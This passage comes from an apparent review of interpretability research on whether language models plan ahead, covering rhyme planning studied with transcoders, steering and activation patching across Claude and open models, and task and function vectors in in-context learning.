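A simpler possible explanation is that the model sometimes followed instructions in its prompt where they didn't apply. Even when a grid had no door, the prompt explained that keys can unlock doors and how to fetch one when a door blocks the way. Any unusual symbol on the map might also attract the model. Researchers could test both explanations by removing the instructions and by replacing the key with an object that has no role in games, such as a spoon. If the model were still drawn to keys but not to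 spoons, that would be much better evidence that it responds to the kind of object.

If the pull is toward keys in general, editing the goal's location would not remove it. Weakening the model's response to keys might help, but it could also stop the model from fetching a key when it needs one to open a locked door.

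## Planned words and rhymes inside language models

In the grid experiments, the prompt specified which square GPT-OSS-20B had to reach, but a rhyming couplet can end in several ways. If the first line ends in "bright", the second could end in "night", "light" or "flight". After the first line, a language model might therefore have a constraint target (any "-ight" word that suits the line) or an instance target, such as "night". It might also have no target yet, and select a rhyme only near the end of the second line. The finished couplet could be the same in all three cases.

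Editing the model's internal representations can help distinguish a planned rhyme from a planned word. If the model holds the rhyme as a constraint, replacing "-ight" with "-ain" should produce lines that end in a variety of words, such as "rain", "pain" and "vain". If it holds the word "night", replacing that with "light" should change the last word but not the rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, distinguish two ways that a model's representation of a future word can affect what it writes. In *forward planning*, the representation causes the model to produce the word later. In *backward planning*, it also causes the model to write earlier words that lead up to it. Hanna and Ameisen say that a model plans only if it does both. In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", for example, a model might represent "Austin" as soon as it has read "Texas",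 and deleting that representation might stop it from writing "Austin". This would be forward planning. It would be backward planning only if the representation also helped to produce "is", which is unlikely because "is" is easy to predict without knowing the capital.

### Transcoders and feature circuits

Language models write one *token* at a time, which is a word or a piece of one. In each layer, *attention heads* bring in information from earlier tokens, and a block of neurons then processes the result at each token separately. Because single neurons often mix unrelated things, researchers may train a *transcoder*, a second network that imitates one of these blocks with units that are easier to interpret. It takes the block's input $h$ and computes

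$$z = f(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \tilde{h} = W_{dec}z + b_{dec},$$

where $\tilde{h}$ is its estimate of the block's output. Each entry of $z$ is a feature. Training penalizes errors in the estimate and also penalizes strong activity across many features, so only a few are active on any input, and each tends to respond to one thing. Hanna and Ameisen's transcoders have 163,840 features for every layer. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and at the words it makes more likely.

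A *feature circuit* is a map of how the active features raise or lower one another on a single prompt, from the input to the predicted token. It is a hypothesis about the model, because the transcoder imitates the real block imperfectly and the method doesn't explain why attention heads attend to particular positions. To test a circuit, researchers change some features from $z$ to $z'$ by adding $W_{dec}(z' - z)$ to the real block's output, then check whether the model's text changes.

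### "Rabbit" and "habit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in 2024. When they gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

They had expected improvisation, in which features for sound and features for meaning would combine at the end of the line to favour "rabbit". But they found that important parts of the circuit were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line:

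1. The word "it" activated features for rhymes with "eet", "it" and "et".
2. These rhyme features activated features for candidate words, including "rabbit" and "habit".
3. At the end of the second line, the "rabbit" features contributed to other features that made the model write "rabbit".

The model seems to have started with a constraint and used it to generate words that fit. At the line break it had at least two candidates, so its target then was more like a shortlist than a single word.

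When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model tended to end the line on "habit" instead. They could also make it end on "green" by injecting a feature from another poem. They tried the edit at each token in turn, and it worked only at the line break.

There was also evidence of backward planning. The "rabbit" features activated features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like" in the middle of the line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and let the model rewrite the whole line, it used a different structure that suited the new ending.

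To test how general this was, researchers injected "rabbit" and "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems. The model ended its line on the injected word 70 per cent of the time. One of the poems began "The silver moon casts its gentle light". The model normally ended the second line with "night", but when "rabbit" was injected it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit".

"Rabbit" doesn't rhyme with "light", so the model's processing of the rhyme after the line break isn't enough to reject a candidate that doesn't fit. This suggests that the model uses the rhyme mainly to generate candidates rather than to check its final choice, though a strong injection might also overwhelm a check that normally works.

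The injected target may be a little broader than one word. One of the lines that Lindsey and colleagues list for the "rabbit" injection ends with "like a timid hare". If the injection caused this, the feature represents the animal as well as the word. The "green" feature also responds to the word, including misspellings of it, in many ordinary contexts, so it isn't reserved for planning.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems. In the rest, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word, even though it has 30 million in total. They also estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their examples from the successes. The results show that Claude can plan a specific word, but they don't measure how often it does.

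### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same abilities in Qwen-3, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba. They built circuits for five models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, starting with a task that requires planning only one word ahead. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should continue with "an" because the word after it will be "accountant".

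The two smallest models always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it. It had features for "accountant" that activated other features, which made "an" more likely. Setting the planned-word features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it more likely where the model had failed to choose it. Boosting randomly chosen features didn't help. The edits had almost no effect where the right article was "a", presumably because "a" is much more common and the model chooses it by default.

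The researchers also tested a simpler explanation that doesn't involve a plan, which is that the "accountant" features might happen to favour "an" directly because of the direction they point in. They boosted the features again while freezing all the others, so that only direct effects remained. The edit was then much weaker, so a lot of the effect must pass through intermediate features.

A separate experiment suggests that the target was often a particular word, such as "accountant", rather than any word that starts with a vowel, which would include "auditor". When Hanna and Ameisen made the models use the wrong article, the best of them still wrote the expected noun in 30 to 40 per cent of cases, as in "a accountant". A model that had planned only the first sound would have switched to a noun that fitted the new article.

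These features may also represent meanings more than exact strings of letters. In a Spanish version of the task, where the model had to choose between "el" and "la", the few planning features the researchers found responded to the English word. English nouns have no grammatical gender, which may be one reason editing the features had little effect on the model's choice of article.

The small models made mistakes even when they could work out the answer. In another task, which asked how many animals were left after some went away, they got the number right but chose the wrong verb, writing things like "there are 1 dog".

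### How Qwen-3 finds a rhyme

Rhyming requires planning over a longer distance. Hanna and Ameisen gave the models 985 first lines. The 14-billion-parameter model found an exact rhyme for about 60 per cent of them, or about 80 per cent if we count words that share only the vowel, such as "craze" and "page".

The larger models mostly showed little sign of a plan when they began the second line. Later in the line, features that detect the approaching end of a line of verse became active. These caused attention heads to attend to the end of the first line and carry its rhyme features into the second, where they stayed active until the model wrote a rhyming word.

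To test this account, the researchers boosted the "near end of line" features too early. The models then rhymed more than two tokens ahead of time, and sometimes kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Suppressing the same features cut the larger models' rhyming to below 20 per cent on couplets they had always rhymed before. So Qwen-3 seems to retrieve the rhyme near the end of the line instead of writing towards a word chosen in advance.

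Qwen-3 represents the rhyme "-ayed" as two conditions, with some features for the vowel and others for the final "d", rather than with a single feature. Many words meet each condition, but the line has to end in one that meets both, as with the cup agent's two conditions. If the two conditions are separate, replacing only the "d" features with "n" features should produce lines that end in words like "rain". Nobody seems to have tried this.

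Hanna and Ameisen replaced all the rhyme features they could find at the end of the first line. They multiplied the original features by −3 and boosted those of a different rhyme to seven times their usual strength. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40 per cent of cases, or up to 60 per cent if a matching vowel is enough to count. Their rule for finding rhyme features was good at excluding irrelevant ones but missed a fair number of real ones, so some of the failures may have occurred because they changed only some of the relevant features.

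Steering also changed the words in the middle of the line, and in the larger models the change was greater than random variation would produce. But these words didn't make the model more likely to produce the new rhyme. The researchers took lines that the model had written with and without steering, removed the last word of each, and asked the model to fill it in while they steered it towards the new rhyme. It produced the new rhyme equally often whether or not the line had been written with steering. Without steering during this test, it completed nearly 60 per cent of the steered lines with the original rhyme. They conclude that Qwen-3 plans rhymes forward but shows little backward planning.

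A few circuits in the larger models contained features that each stood for a specific word. For example, a feature for saying "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen boosted such features in the middle of simple children's stories. In one story, this changed a girl's action from "saw a cat and started to follow it" to "saw a cat in the night". This looks like backward planning over a short phrase. But even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10 per cent of the edited stories contained the word, stayed coherent and adapted the preceding words to it. When Qwen-3 has an instance target in a couplet, it seems to form the target late and use it only locally.

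### Steering a rhyme and steering a word

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested far more models with a simpler method. They used 23 open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each of ten rhymes, they averaged a model's activations at the end of 85 first lines. To steer a new poem, they then added 1.5 times the difference between two of these averages to the activations at a single token.

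Steering produced the target rhyme about as often as the models produced the correct rhyme without it, except in a couple of models that were already bad at rhyming. For example, without steering, Gemma-2-9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

The researchers also used a *sparse autoencoder*, which is like a transcoder except that it reconstructs the activations at one place instead of predicting a block's output. In Gemma-2-9B, they found a feature that responds to words rhyming with "night". It is also active at the line break after the first line of a couplet, when the next line has to rhyme, but not at the line break after the second. When they used this feature to steer a couplet whose first line ended in "weep", 832 of 1,000 attempts ended in an "-ight" rhyme.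 The sample lines end in "night", "bright", "light" and "might", so the edit fixed the sound but left the choice of word open, as we would expect if it changed a constraint.

Steering towards one word worked less well. Maar and colleagues collected first lines that strongly suggested either "night" or "light", and took the difference between the two sets' activations at the line break. They applied it to a couplet whose first line ended in "tight". Both words rhyme with "tight", so the edit had to do more than change the rhyme. The edit changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 per cent in Gemma-2-9B and 50 per cent in Gemma-3-27B.

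This is the most direct comparison of constraint and instance in an open model, and it favours the constraint. However, the test used only a handful of lines to compute the vector and one couplet to try it on. The shortage of lines probably doesn't fully explain the result, because a few examples were enough to steer the most capable models' rhymes. The larger effect in Gemma-3-27B could mean that bigger models are more likely to plan a specific word, as the researchers suggest. It could also mean that the vector represents a theme, since lines leading up to "night" are likely to be about evening or darkness.

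Maar and colleagues disagree with Hanna and Ameisen about backward planning. They removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model complete the second line. If that line doesn't prepare for its rhyme, the model should produce the right sound no more often than chance. All 23 models did better than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme nearly as often as unsteered lines led to theirs.

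A difference between the two tests could explain this. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the model still had access to the first line, and the researchers were steering it towards the new rhyme while it filled in the gap. These influences could hide a small contribution from the words in between. Maar and colleagues removed both influences, so even slight preparation would be visible. Their result might still overstate planning for sound, because words that rhyme with "night" also tend to share a theme. A line about darkness could lead to "night" or "light" even if the model hadn't prepared for either.

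The researchers also found planning in question answering. In every model, steering towards a different answer changed the article before it from "an" to "a" or the reverse. For one arithmetic question, Gemma-3-27B normally answered that there "are 3" keys left. With steering towards "1", it wrote "is" in 93 per cent of cases and "1" in 58 per cent. When the researchers wrote "is" for it, the model never answered "1", so steering must have changed the planned number as well as the verb. Steering was unusually successful on this question. Across all the test questions, it changed the number in fewer than 10 per cent of cases.

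### Where the model reads the rhyme from

An edit at the last word of the first line is hard to interpret as evidence of planning. If that word is "fright" and researchers overwrite its activations with those of "fear", even a model with no plan would rhyme with "fear", because it could retrieve "fear" from that position near the end of the second line. An edit at the line break is more informative because the line break has no sound of its own, so the model must have moved any rhyme information there from another position.

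In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared the two positions in 14 models from the Qwen-3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They first trained probes to predict the word that would end the second line. In the largest model of each family, information about that word was concentrated at the line break, where the probes did clearly better than at the next token.

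They then patched in activations from runs with a different rhyme. Patching at the line break had a substantial effect only in Gemma-3-27B, which switched to the other rhyme in up to 63 per cent of attempts. The other models, including Gemma-3-12B, almost never did. Patching at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in nearly all the models, with peaks of 74 per cent in Qwen-3-32B and 86 per cent in Llama-3.1-70B. So in most of the models, the rhyme can be read from the activations at the line break, but the model gets it from the rhyming word itself.

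In Gemma-3-27B, the last word loses its influence on the rhyme around layer 30 of 62, as the line break gains it. Ma and Rui traced this change to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 that carry the rhyme from the last word to the line break. Patching any single head had no effect, but patching all five with only the information that came from the last word made the model produce the other rhyme in 57 per cent of attempts. That is 90 per cent of the effect of replacing everything at the line break.

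Maar and colleagues had also found that the line break mattered much more in Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-2-9B than in most other models. In Gemma-2-9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test, two attention heads carry the rhyme from the end of the first line to the words of the second. In four couplets, patching those two heads reproduced 59 to 93 per cent of steering's effect on the next word.

All of Ma and Rui's patching results come from five pairs of prompts, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 63 per cent figure runs from 48 to 78 per cent. Their measure also counts any word with the right sound as a success. In one pair, they patched in activations from a line ending in "night", and the model ended its own line with "eerie light". We can therefore tell from these results where Gemma-3-27B keeps the rhyme, but not whether it has also chosen a word by then.

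### Planning and improvisation in the same model

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit."

The researchers use two criteria for planning. An early feature must favour a particular future token, and suppressing that feature must change the next token, change something in between, and make the future token disappear. No feature met both criteria in this poem. The circuit for "habit" contained features for sounds such as "et" and for compulsion, as in "had to grab" and "must". The "habit" features mattered only at the last word. This closely resembles the improvisation that Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find in Claude.

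Nainani and colleagues' first criterion tests for instance targets. A feature for a rhyme could fail it, because the feature might favour so many words that the one the model eventually writes isn't near the top of its list. The verdict of improvisation therefore means only that the model hadn't chosen "habit" in advance. The sound of the word may still have been constrained, as the sound features suggest.

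The same model sometimes did plan when writing code. Of 60 programming tasks it could solve, the researchers classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, and could not classify the rest. One task was to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which the program refers to as element 1. The model wrote a comma after the name of the list partly because it was going to write "1" several tokens later. When the researchers suppressed the feature for "1", the model closed the bracket instead and never sorted by the second element.

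They also tested a version of Gemma-2-2B without the training that teaches a model to follow instructions. It solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In one failure, it had features for two competing future tokens, a correct "2" and an incorrect minus sign. Suppressing the minus sign let the "2" determine the result, and the model produced the right formula. The same thing happened with "rabbit" and "habit", where removing one word let the other determine the result.

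### Whether single neurons would do as well

All of these accounts depend on what the researchers treat as a feature. Lindsey and colleagues give the usual reason for not using neurons: models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they have to mix several concepts in one neuron. But as of late 2026, some researchers question how much this matters. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise", and proposes that a small set of neurons firing together may explain the features that no single neuron does. If so, transcoder circuits may be more compact partly because each feature merges several neurons.

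If this is right, we shouldn't conclude much from the number of features a rhyme has. Gemma-2-9B has a single feature for "-ight" in one sparse autoencoder, while Qwen-3's transcoders divide "-ayed" into a vowel and a consonant. The models themselves may differ, or the two methods may divide similar activity differently. Changing only the consonant in both models would be a better test, because the result would depend on how each model behaves when half the rhyme changes, not on how researchers count features.

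The finding that an edit changed the last word of a line holds whatever we call the thing edited. The debate matters more for negative results. For example, in the poems where Lindsey and colleagues found no planned word, the neurons might contain a plan that the transcoder missed. Circuits built from neurons would also make models easier to compare, because nobody would have to train a transcoder for each one.

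### Why Claude and the open models may differ

The main disagreement is over when a model selects a word. Claude 3.5 Haiku can select one at the line break and then write a line that leads up to that word. The open models mostly represent only a rhyme at that stage. The table compares the edits that support these conclusions.

| Study | Model | What the edit replaced | Poems tested | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
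| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | planned word | 25 | 70% |
| Maar and colleagues | Gemma-3-27B | planned word | 1 | up to 50% |
| Ma and Rui | Gemma-3-27B | everything at the line break | 5 pairs | 63% |
| Hanna and Ameisen | larger Qwen-3 models | rhyme | hundreds | about 40% |

The percentages aren't directly comparable. The first two rows count a specific word, and the others count any word with the right sound. Also, the 50 per cent figure is a change in probability, whereas the others are success rates.

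Scale probably explains part of the difference. Within the Qwen-3 family, planning improves with size, and Gemma-3 models use the line break only at 27 billion parameters. Anthropic hasn't published the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku, but it is more capable than most of the models in the comparison. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because Gemma-2-9B uses the line break and Llama-3.1-70B doesn't. Some difference in architecture or training must also matter, but nobody has identified it.

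The methods also differ in what they can detect. Lindsey and colleagues had features for individual words, so they could find and inject instance targets. Most experiments on open models edited a rhyme and counted rhymes, so they could have missed a planned word. No one has repeated the Claude experiment on a large open model by injecting a single word's feature at the line break of a few dozen poems. Until someone does, the evidence that open models lack early instance targets is fairly weak, and weakest for Gemma-3-27B.

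The evidence that models plan a rhyme is much stronger than the evidence that they plan a specific word, since researchers using different methods found planned rhymes in models from several families. Changing the rhyme is therefore the more dependable way to redirect a model, but it controls only the sound. Choosing the exact word requires editing the model's representation of a specific planned word, and Qwen-3 may not have one until the last few words of the line.

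Rhyme may also be an unusually easy case. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports that small models have dedicated transcoder features for groups of rhyming words, but no comparable features for types of code or cooking terms. It attributes this to the amount of poetry and nursery rhymes on the web. As evidence, it cites a test in which bolding the rhyming words with web formatting raised the rate of rhyming from 78 to 81 per cent, a small change. The models might still plan when they write code or recipes, but this method wouldn't find the plan because it needs a feature for each kind of ending.

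## Task vectors: whether a task is stored as a rule or as an example

A language model can work out a task from a few examples in its prompt and apply it to new inputs. If the prompt is "hot → cold, up → down, big →", most language models continue with "small" without being told to give opposites. Researchers call this ability *in-context learning*. The weights don't change while the model reads the examples, so whatever it has worked out about the task must be in its activations.

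The activations at the last arrow might hold the rule "give the opposite", which is a constraint because "small", "little" and "tiny" all satisfy it for "big". They might hold only a category, the kind of word the task calls for, or they might already hold an instance, "small". They might also hold something like a single worked example, which later layers have to compare with "big" to find the answer.

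### Extracting and injecting a task vector

Two research groups independently found in 2023 that a single vector can replace the examples. The simpler method comes from Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. For opposites, it works like this:

1. Run the model on "hot → cold, up → down, dark →". The word "dark" is a dummy query, and the model's answer to it doesn't matter.
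2. Record the activations at the last arrow in a middle layer. These are the *task vector*.
3. Run the model on "big →", with no examples.
4. At the same layer, overwrite the arrow's activations with the task vector and let the remaining layers produce an answer.

Hendel and colleagues tried this on 18 tasks, such as translating words, naming capitals and making nouns plural, in seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The models kept about 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy they had with the full prompt. With neither the examples nor the vector, they managed only 10 to 20 per cent. (The name "task vector" comes from earlier work on differences between weights.)

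The dummy query rules out the possibility that the arrow held only an instance, the answer to "dark". If it had, the model would have answered "light" when given "big".

The vector can also override the examples in a prompt. Hendel and colleagues prompted a model with examples of verbs changing from present to past, but injected a vector taken from prompts that turned "go" into "going". The model produced the "-ing" form in 95 per cent of cases. In two other pairs of conflicting tasks, its output matched the vector's task in 77 and 78 per cent of cases.

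Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built their vector from a few attention heads. To find the right heads, they jumbled the examples in a prompt so that the answers no longer matched the inputs. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts for the same task, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The *function vector* for a task $t$ is the sum of the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects:

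$$v_t = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}_j^{\,t}.$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of chosen heads and $\bar{a}_j^{\,t}$ is the average output of head $j$ on prompts for the task. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, ten of the 448 heads were enough to build the vector. The researchers added it to the activations at the last token of a prompt without examples, much as in the rhyme-steering experiments. This raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent in GPT-J and from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent in Llama 2 70B. These figures include only questions that each model answered correctly when given ten examples.

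Function vectors also work in ordinary prose, so they don't depend on the arrows or the layout of the original examples. When GPT-J continued sentences like "The word 'big' means", it gave the opposite in 1.5 per cent of cases without the antonym vector and 55.2 per cent with it. With the vector for capitals, it continued "A couple years ago I visited Italy, and I was" with "in Rome".

### More than the kind of answer

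The vector could still produce these results if it stored only a category. The vector for capitals might mean only "some capital city", with later layers picking the capital that goes best with "Italy". This has some support, because when Todd and colleagues converted the vector directly into word probabilities, the top words were "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid".

To test whether such a list of words is all that matters, they built new vectors that favoured the same top 100 words by the same amounts. For capitals, accuracy fell from 83.2 to 58.1 per cent, so favouring the right category of word accounts for much of the accuracy. For antonyms, it fell from 48.2 to 4.8 per cent. This makes sense, because almost any adjective is the opposite of something, so a list of likely answers does little to identify the right one. Matching the probabilities of all 50,000 words in the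 vocabulary brought antonyms back to 39.6 per cent, but gave lower accuracy on capitals than matching only the top 100.

Nor can the vector simply carry a word to its opposite. Suppose adding $v$ to the vector for "big" gave the vector for "small", and adding it to "small" gave "big". Writing $w$ and $w'$ for the two words,

$$w + v = w' \quad\text{and}\quad w' + v = w,$$

so $2v = 0$, and the two words would have to be identical. Since the same function vector does produce opposites in both directions, it must trigger a computation in later layers. This fits the finding that function vectors have almost no effect when researchers add them near the end of the network, where little computation remains.

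Some tasks also seem to have separable parts. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", a model might have to name the capital of the last country. Todd and colleagues built a vector for this task from vectors for three others:

$$v_{\text{last, capital}} = v_{\text{last, copy}} + v_{\text{first, capital}} - v_{\text{first, copy}}.$$

In GPT-J, the combined vector gave the right answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a vector taken directly from examples of the task and 32 per cent for the full prompt. This looks like a target made of two conditions, which word to use and what to do with it, and an editor could change either. But the method isn't reliable. When the task was to translate the last word into French, the combined vector was right only 6 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the full prompt.

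Results like these led many researchers to think of the vector as a rule. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025), for instance, describes the vector for opposites as encoding the idea of finding an antonym, independent of particular word pairs.

### The conjecture of a blended example

In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) propose instead that a task vector acts as one worked example, blended from the examples in the prompt. On this account, "hot → cold" and "up → down" would merge into a single pair whose input mixes "hot" and "up" and whose output mixes "cold" and "down". Given "big", the model would then answer as if it had seen that one pair.

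Their argument starts from a simplified transformer. Each input is a vector $x_i$, each output is a vector $y_i$, and the task is to multiply by an unknown matrix. Ignoring constants, the best a single attention layer can do in the basic case is predict

$$\hat{y} = \sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

for a new input $x$. In other words, the layer compares $x$ with the input of each example and adds up the outputs, giving more weight to the examples that match better. This is the same as estimating the matrix as $\sum_i y_i x_i^{\top}$. With several examples, the estimate can send different inputs in many different directions.

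A task vector leaves only the blend. If $\beta_i$ is the weight of example $i$, its input is $\bar{x} = \sum_i \beta_i x_i$ and its output is $\bar{y} = \sum_i \beta_i y_i$, so the prediction becomes

$$\hat{y} = \bar{y}\,(\bar{x} \cdot x).$$

The part in brackets is a number, so every prediction is a multiple of $\bar{y}$, whatever the input. The matrix $\bar{y}\bar{x}^{\top}$ has *rank one*, meaning that all its outputs lie on a single line.

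For example, suppose a task turns "a" into "A" and "A" into "a", where "a" is the vector $(1, 0)$ and "A" is $(0, 1)$. With both examples in the prompt, the layer swaps the letters correctly. If we blend the examples equally, $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are both $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, and the prediction is $(\tfrac14, \tfrac14)$ for either letter. This prediction is equally close to "a" and "A", so it doesn't determine which letter to output.

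Dong and colleagues prove a more general version. Suppose a rank-one matrix $W = ab^{\top}$ maps a non-zero vector $x$ to $y$ and $y$ back to $x$.

1. Since $y = Wx = a(b \cdot x)$, applying $W$ again gives $Wy = (b \cdot a)\,a(b \cdot x) = (b \cdot a)\,y$.
2. But $Wy = x$, so $x = cy$, where $c = b \cdot a$.
3. Then $y = Wx = cWy = cx = c^2y$, so $c^2 = 1$ and $c$ is either 1 or −1.

Hence $y = x$ or $y = -x$, so a rank-one matrix cannot swap any other pair. Both cases are possible, since $xx^{\top}/\lVert x \rVert^2$ sends $x$ to itself and its negative sends $x$ to $-x$.

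### Swapping letter case

This implies that a single task vector should be able to turn lower case into upper case, or upper into lower, but not do both. Dong and colleagues tested this prediction on a real language model, Llama-7B, with ten examples per prompt. For the two-way task, the prompts mixed both directions, as in "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →". The table gives the share of correct answers for this and a few other tasks.

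| Task | First direction, task vector | Reverse, task vector | Both at once, task vector | Both at once, full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case to upper case | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| "go" to "going" | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| English to French | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Copying a letter | – | – | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Antonyms | – | – | 0.73 | 0.83 |

Letter case is the cleanest test because the model never failed at the two-way task with the full prompt, so the drop to 0.55 must come from replacing the examples with a vector. When the model made an error, it usually gave the right letter in the wrong case. In translation, the model also did poorly with the full prompt, so the effect of the vector is harder to isolate.

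*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as formed only if the model does nearly as well with the vector as with the examples, and better than with neither. By that standard, Llama-7B forms a vector for each direction but not for the swap.

Copying and antonyms are the exceptions that the proof allows. When a model copies a letter, the output equals the input, so $y = x$. Dong and colleagues treat antonyms as $y = -x$, with the vectors for a word and its opposite pointing in opposite directions. Each task is its own inverse. The task vector did nearly as well as the full prompt on copying and reasonably well on antonyms.

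### How far the rank-one argument reaches

Taken literally, the argument rules out too much. A rank-one matrix sends every input to a multiple of the same vector, so it couldn't turn "a" into "A" and "b" into "B" unless the vectors for the two capitals were multiples of each other. But the task vector for upper case worked on 91 per cent of inputs. Copying has the same problem. The proof considers one pair of words at a time, but a rank-one matrix that copies "A" would also turn "B" into a multiple of "A".

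The exceptions may also have other explanations. Todd and colleagues found that GPT-J often repeats a word like "Sunday" when it has no examples to follow, so a model may need little help from a vector to copy. Antonyms such as "hot" and "cold" occur in similar sentences, and language models tend to represent such words as similar in most respects. Their representations may be opposite along one dimension, such as temperature, but $y = -x$ would require them to be opposite along every dimension.

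A real model's many layers can do things a single matrix can't. Todd and colleagues extracted a function vector from examples of moving to the next item in a list. With this vector, GPT-J answered "Monday" for "Sunday", "January" for "December" and "a" for "z". A rank-one matrix couldn't map each day of the week to the next and Sunday back to Monday. The vector may activate abilities already stored in the weights, as the offset argument suggests.

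The letter-case result could also arise if the model chooses between upper and lower case before the researchers record the vector. If the query before the last arrow is "D", the arrow may hold only "make it lower case" by the middle layers, which is enough to answer "D". Injecting that vector into a prompt with "e" would give the right letter in the wrong case, and such mismatches would occur about half the time. The full rule would then have existed in the model, but earlier or elsewhere. Researchers could test this by checking whether the errors depend on the case of the query used to make the vector. If vectors from upper-case queries always produce lower case, they hold one half of the rule, not a blend of examples.

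Dong and colleagues have two other pieces of evidence for blending. In Llama-7B, the last arrow draws information from all the examples' outputs in the layer just before the one where injection works best. In small transformers trained on artificial tasks, a task vector was about as useful as one real example. But we'd also expect the first finding if the model were working out a rule, since it has to get the rule from the examples.

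They also tried injecting a separate vector at every arrow in a prompt that already contained examples. If each vector acts as an extra example, this should help most with two-way tasks. On these tasks, Llama-13B was right 67.2 per cent of the time with four real examples alone, 70.4 per cent with one vector added, and 72.5 per cent with a vector added at every arrow. The gain is in the expected direction but small.

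The letter-case result therefore shows that one fixed vector can fail to carry a rule the model can follow, but it is weaker evidence that the vector is literally an example.

Later work also suggests that fixed vectors leave something out. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, compare the probabilities a model assigns to each answer with the vector and with the full prompt. This is stricter than checking whether the top answer is right. They then replace the fixed vector with one that depends on the query. If $h(x)$ is the model's final activation for query $x$ without examples, they add

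$$v(x) = M\,h(x),$$

where they choose the matrix $M$ to reproduce, as closely as possible, the change that real examples make. Across eight classification benchmarks and five models, this improved average accuracy by 9.2 per cent over earlier methods.

This fits the idea that examples affect different queries differently. Such a vector could in principle swap letter case, since it can push "a" one way and "A" the other. But the researchers fitted the matrix to the model's behaviour, so its success doesn't show that the model stores the task in this form. The benchmarks also mostly involve judgements such as whether a film review is positive, which don't test two-way rules.

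Rules that depend on sentence structure are harder to capture with task vectors than rules for single words. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, used sentences such as "I do not call customer service often". The tasks included finding the negating word, here "not", and the part of the sentence it applies to, "call customer service often". They tested GPT-J and Qwen3-4B, counting only sentences that the models got right with ten examples. Vectors for finding the negating word reached about 90 per cent accuracy in GPT-J and 80 per cent in Qwen3-4B, but vectors for finding what it applies to reached between 0 and 50 per cent.

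Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that the second task might be harder because the answer has several words, or because the models haven't learned the concept. The number of words can't be the whole reason, because GPT-J's vectors also had little effect when the model had to output only the last word of the negated part.

### Heads that cause the answer and heads that recognize the concept

Even a vector that works may not represent the rule in a general form. An antonym vector could encode "give the opposite" or something narrower, like "give the opposite as a single English word". In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested this by presenting each of seven relations, including synonyms, antonyms, and cause and effect, in three formats: English word pairs, word pairs in French or Spanish, and English multiple-choice questions. They used four Llama 3.1 and Qwen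 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

The researchers selected attention heads in two ways. For the first, they used Todd and colleagues' method, which finds heads whose outputs help cause the right answer, but averaged the effects over all three formats. For the second, they compared each head's outputs on every pair of 1,050 prompts. A head scored highly if its outputs were more similar when two prompts shared a relation than when they didn't, whatever the format. The *concept vector* is the sum of the outputs of the highest-scoring heads.

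The two methods ranked almost entirely different heads at the top. In all four models, the two top-five lists shared no heads. The top-20 lists shared at most four, and none in Llama-3.1-70B. The overlap was greater further down, with 6 to 39 heads shared among the top 100. Both kinds of head occur in similar layers.

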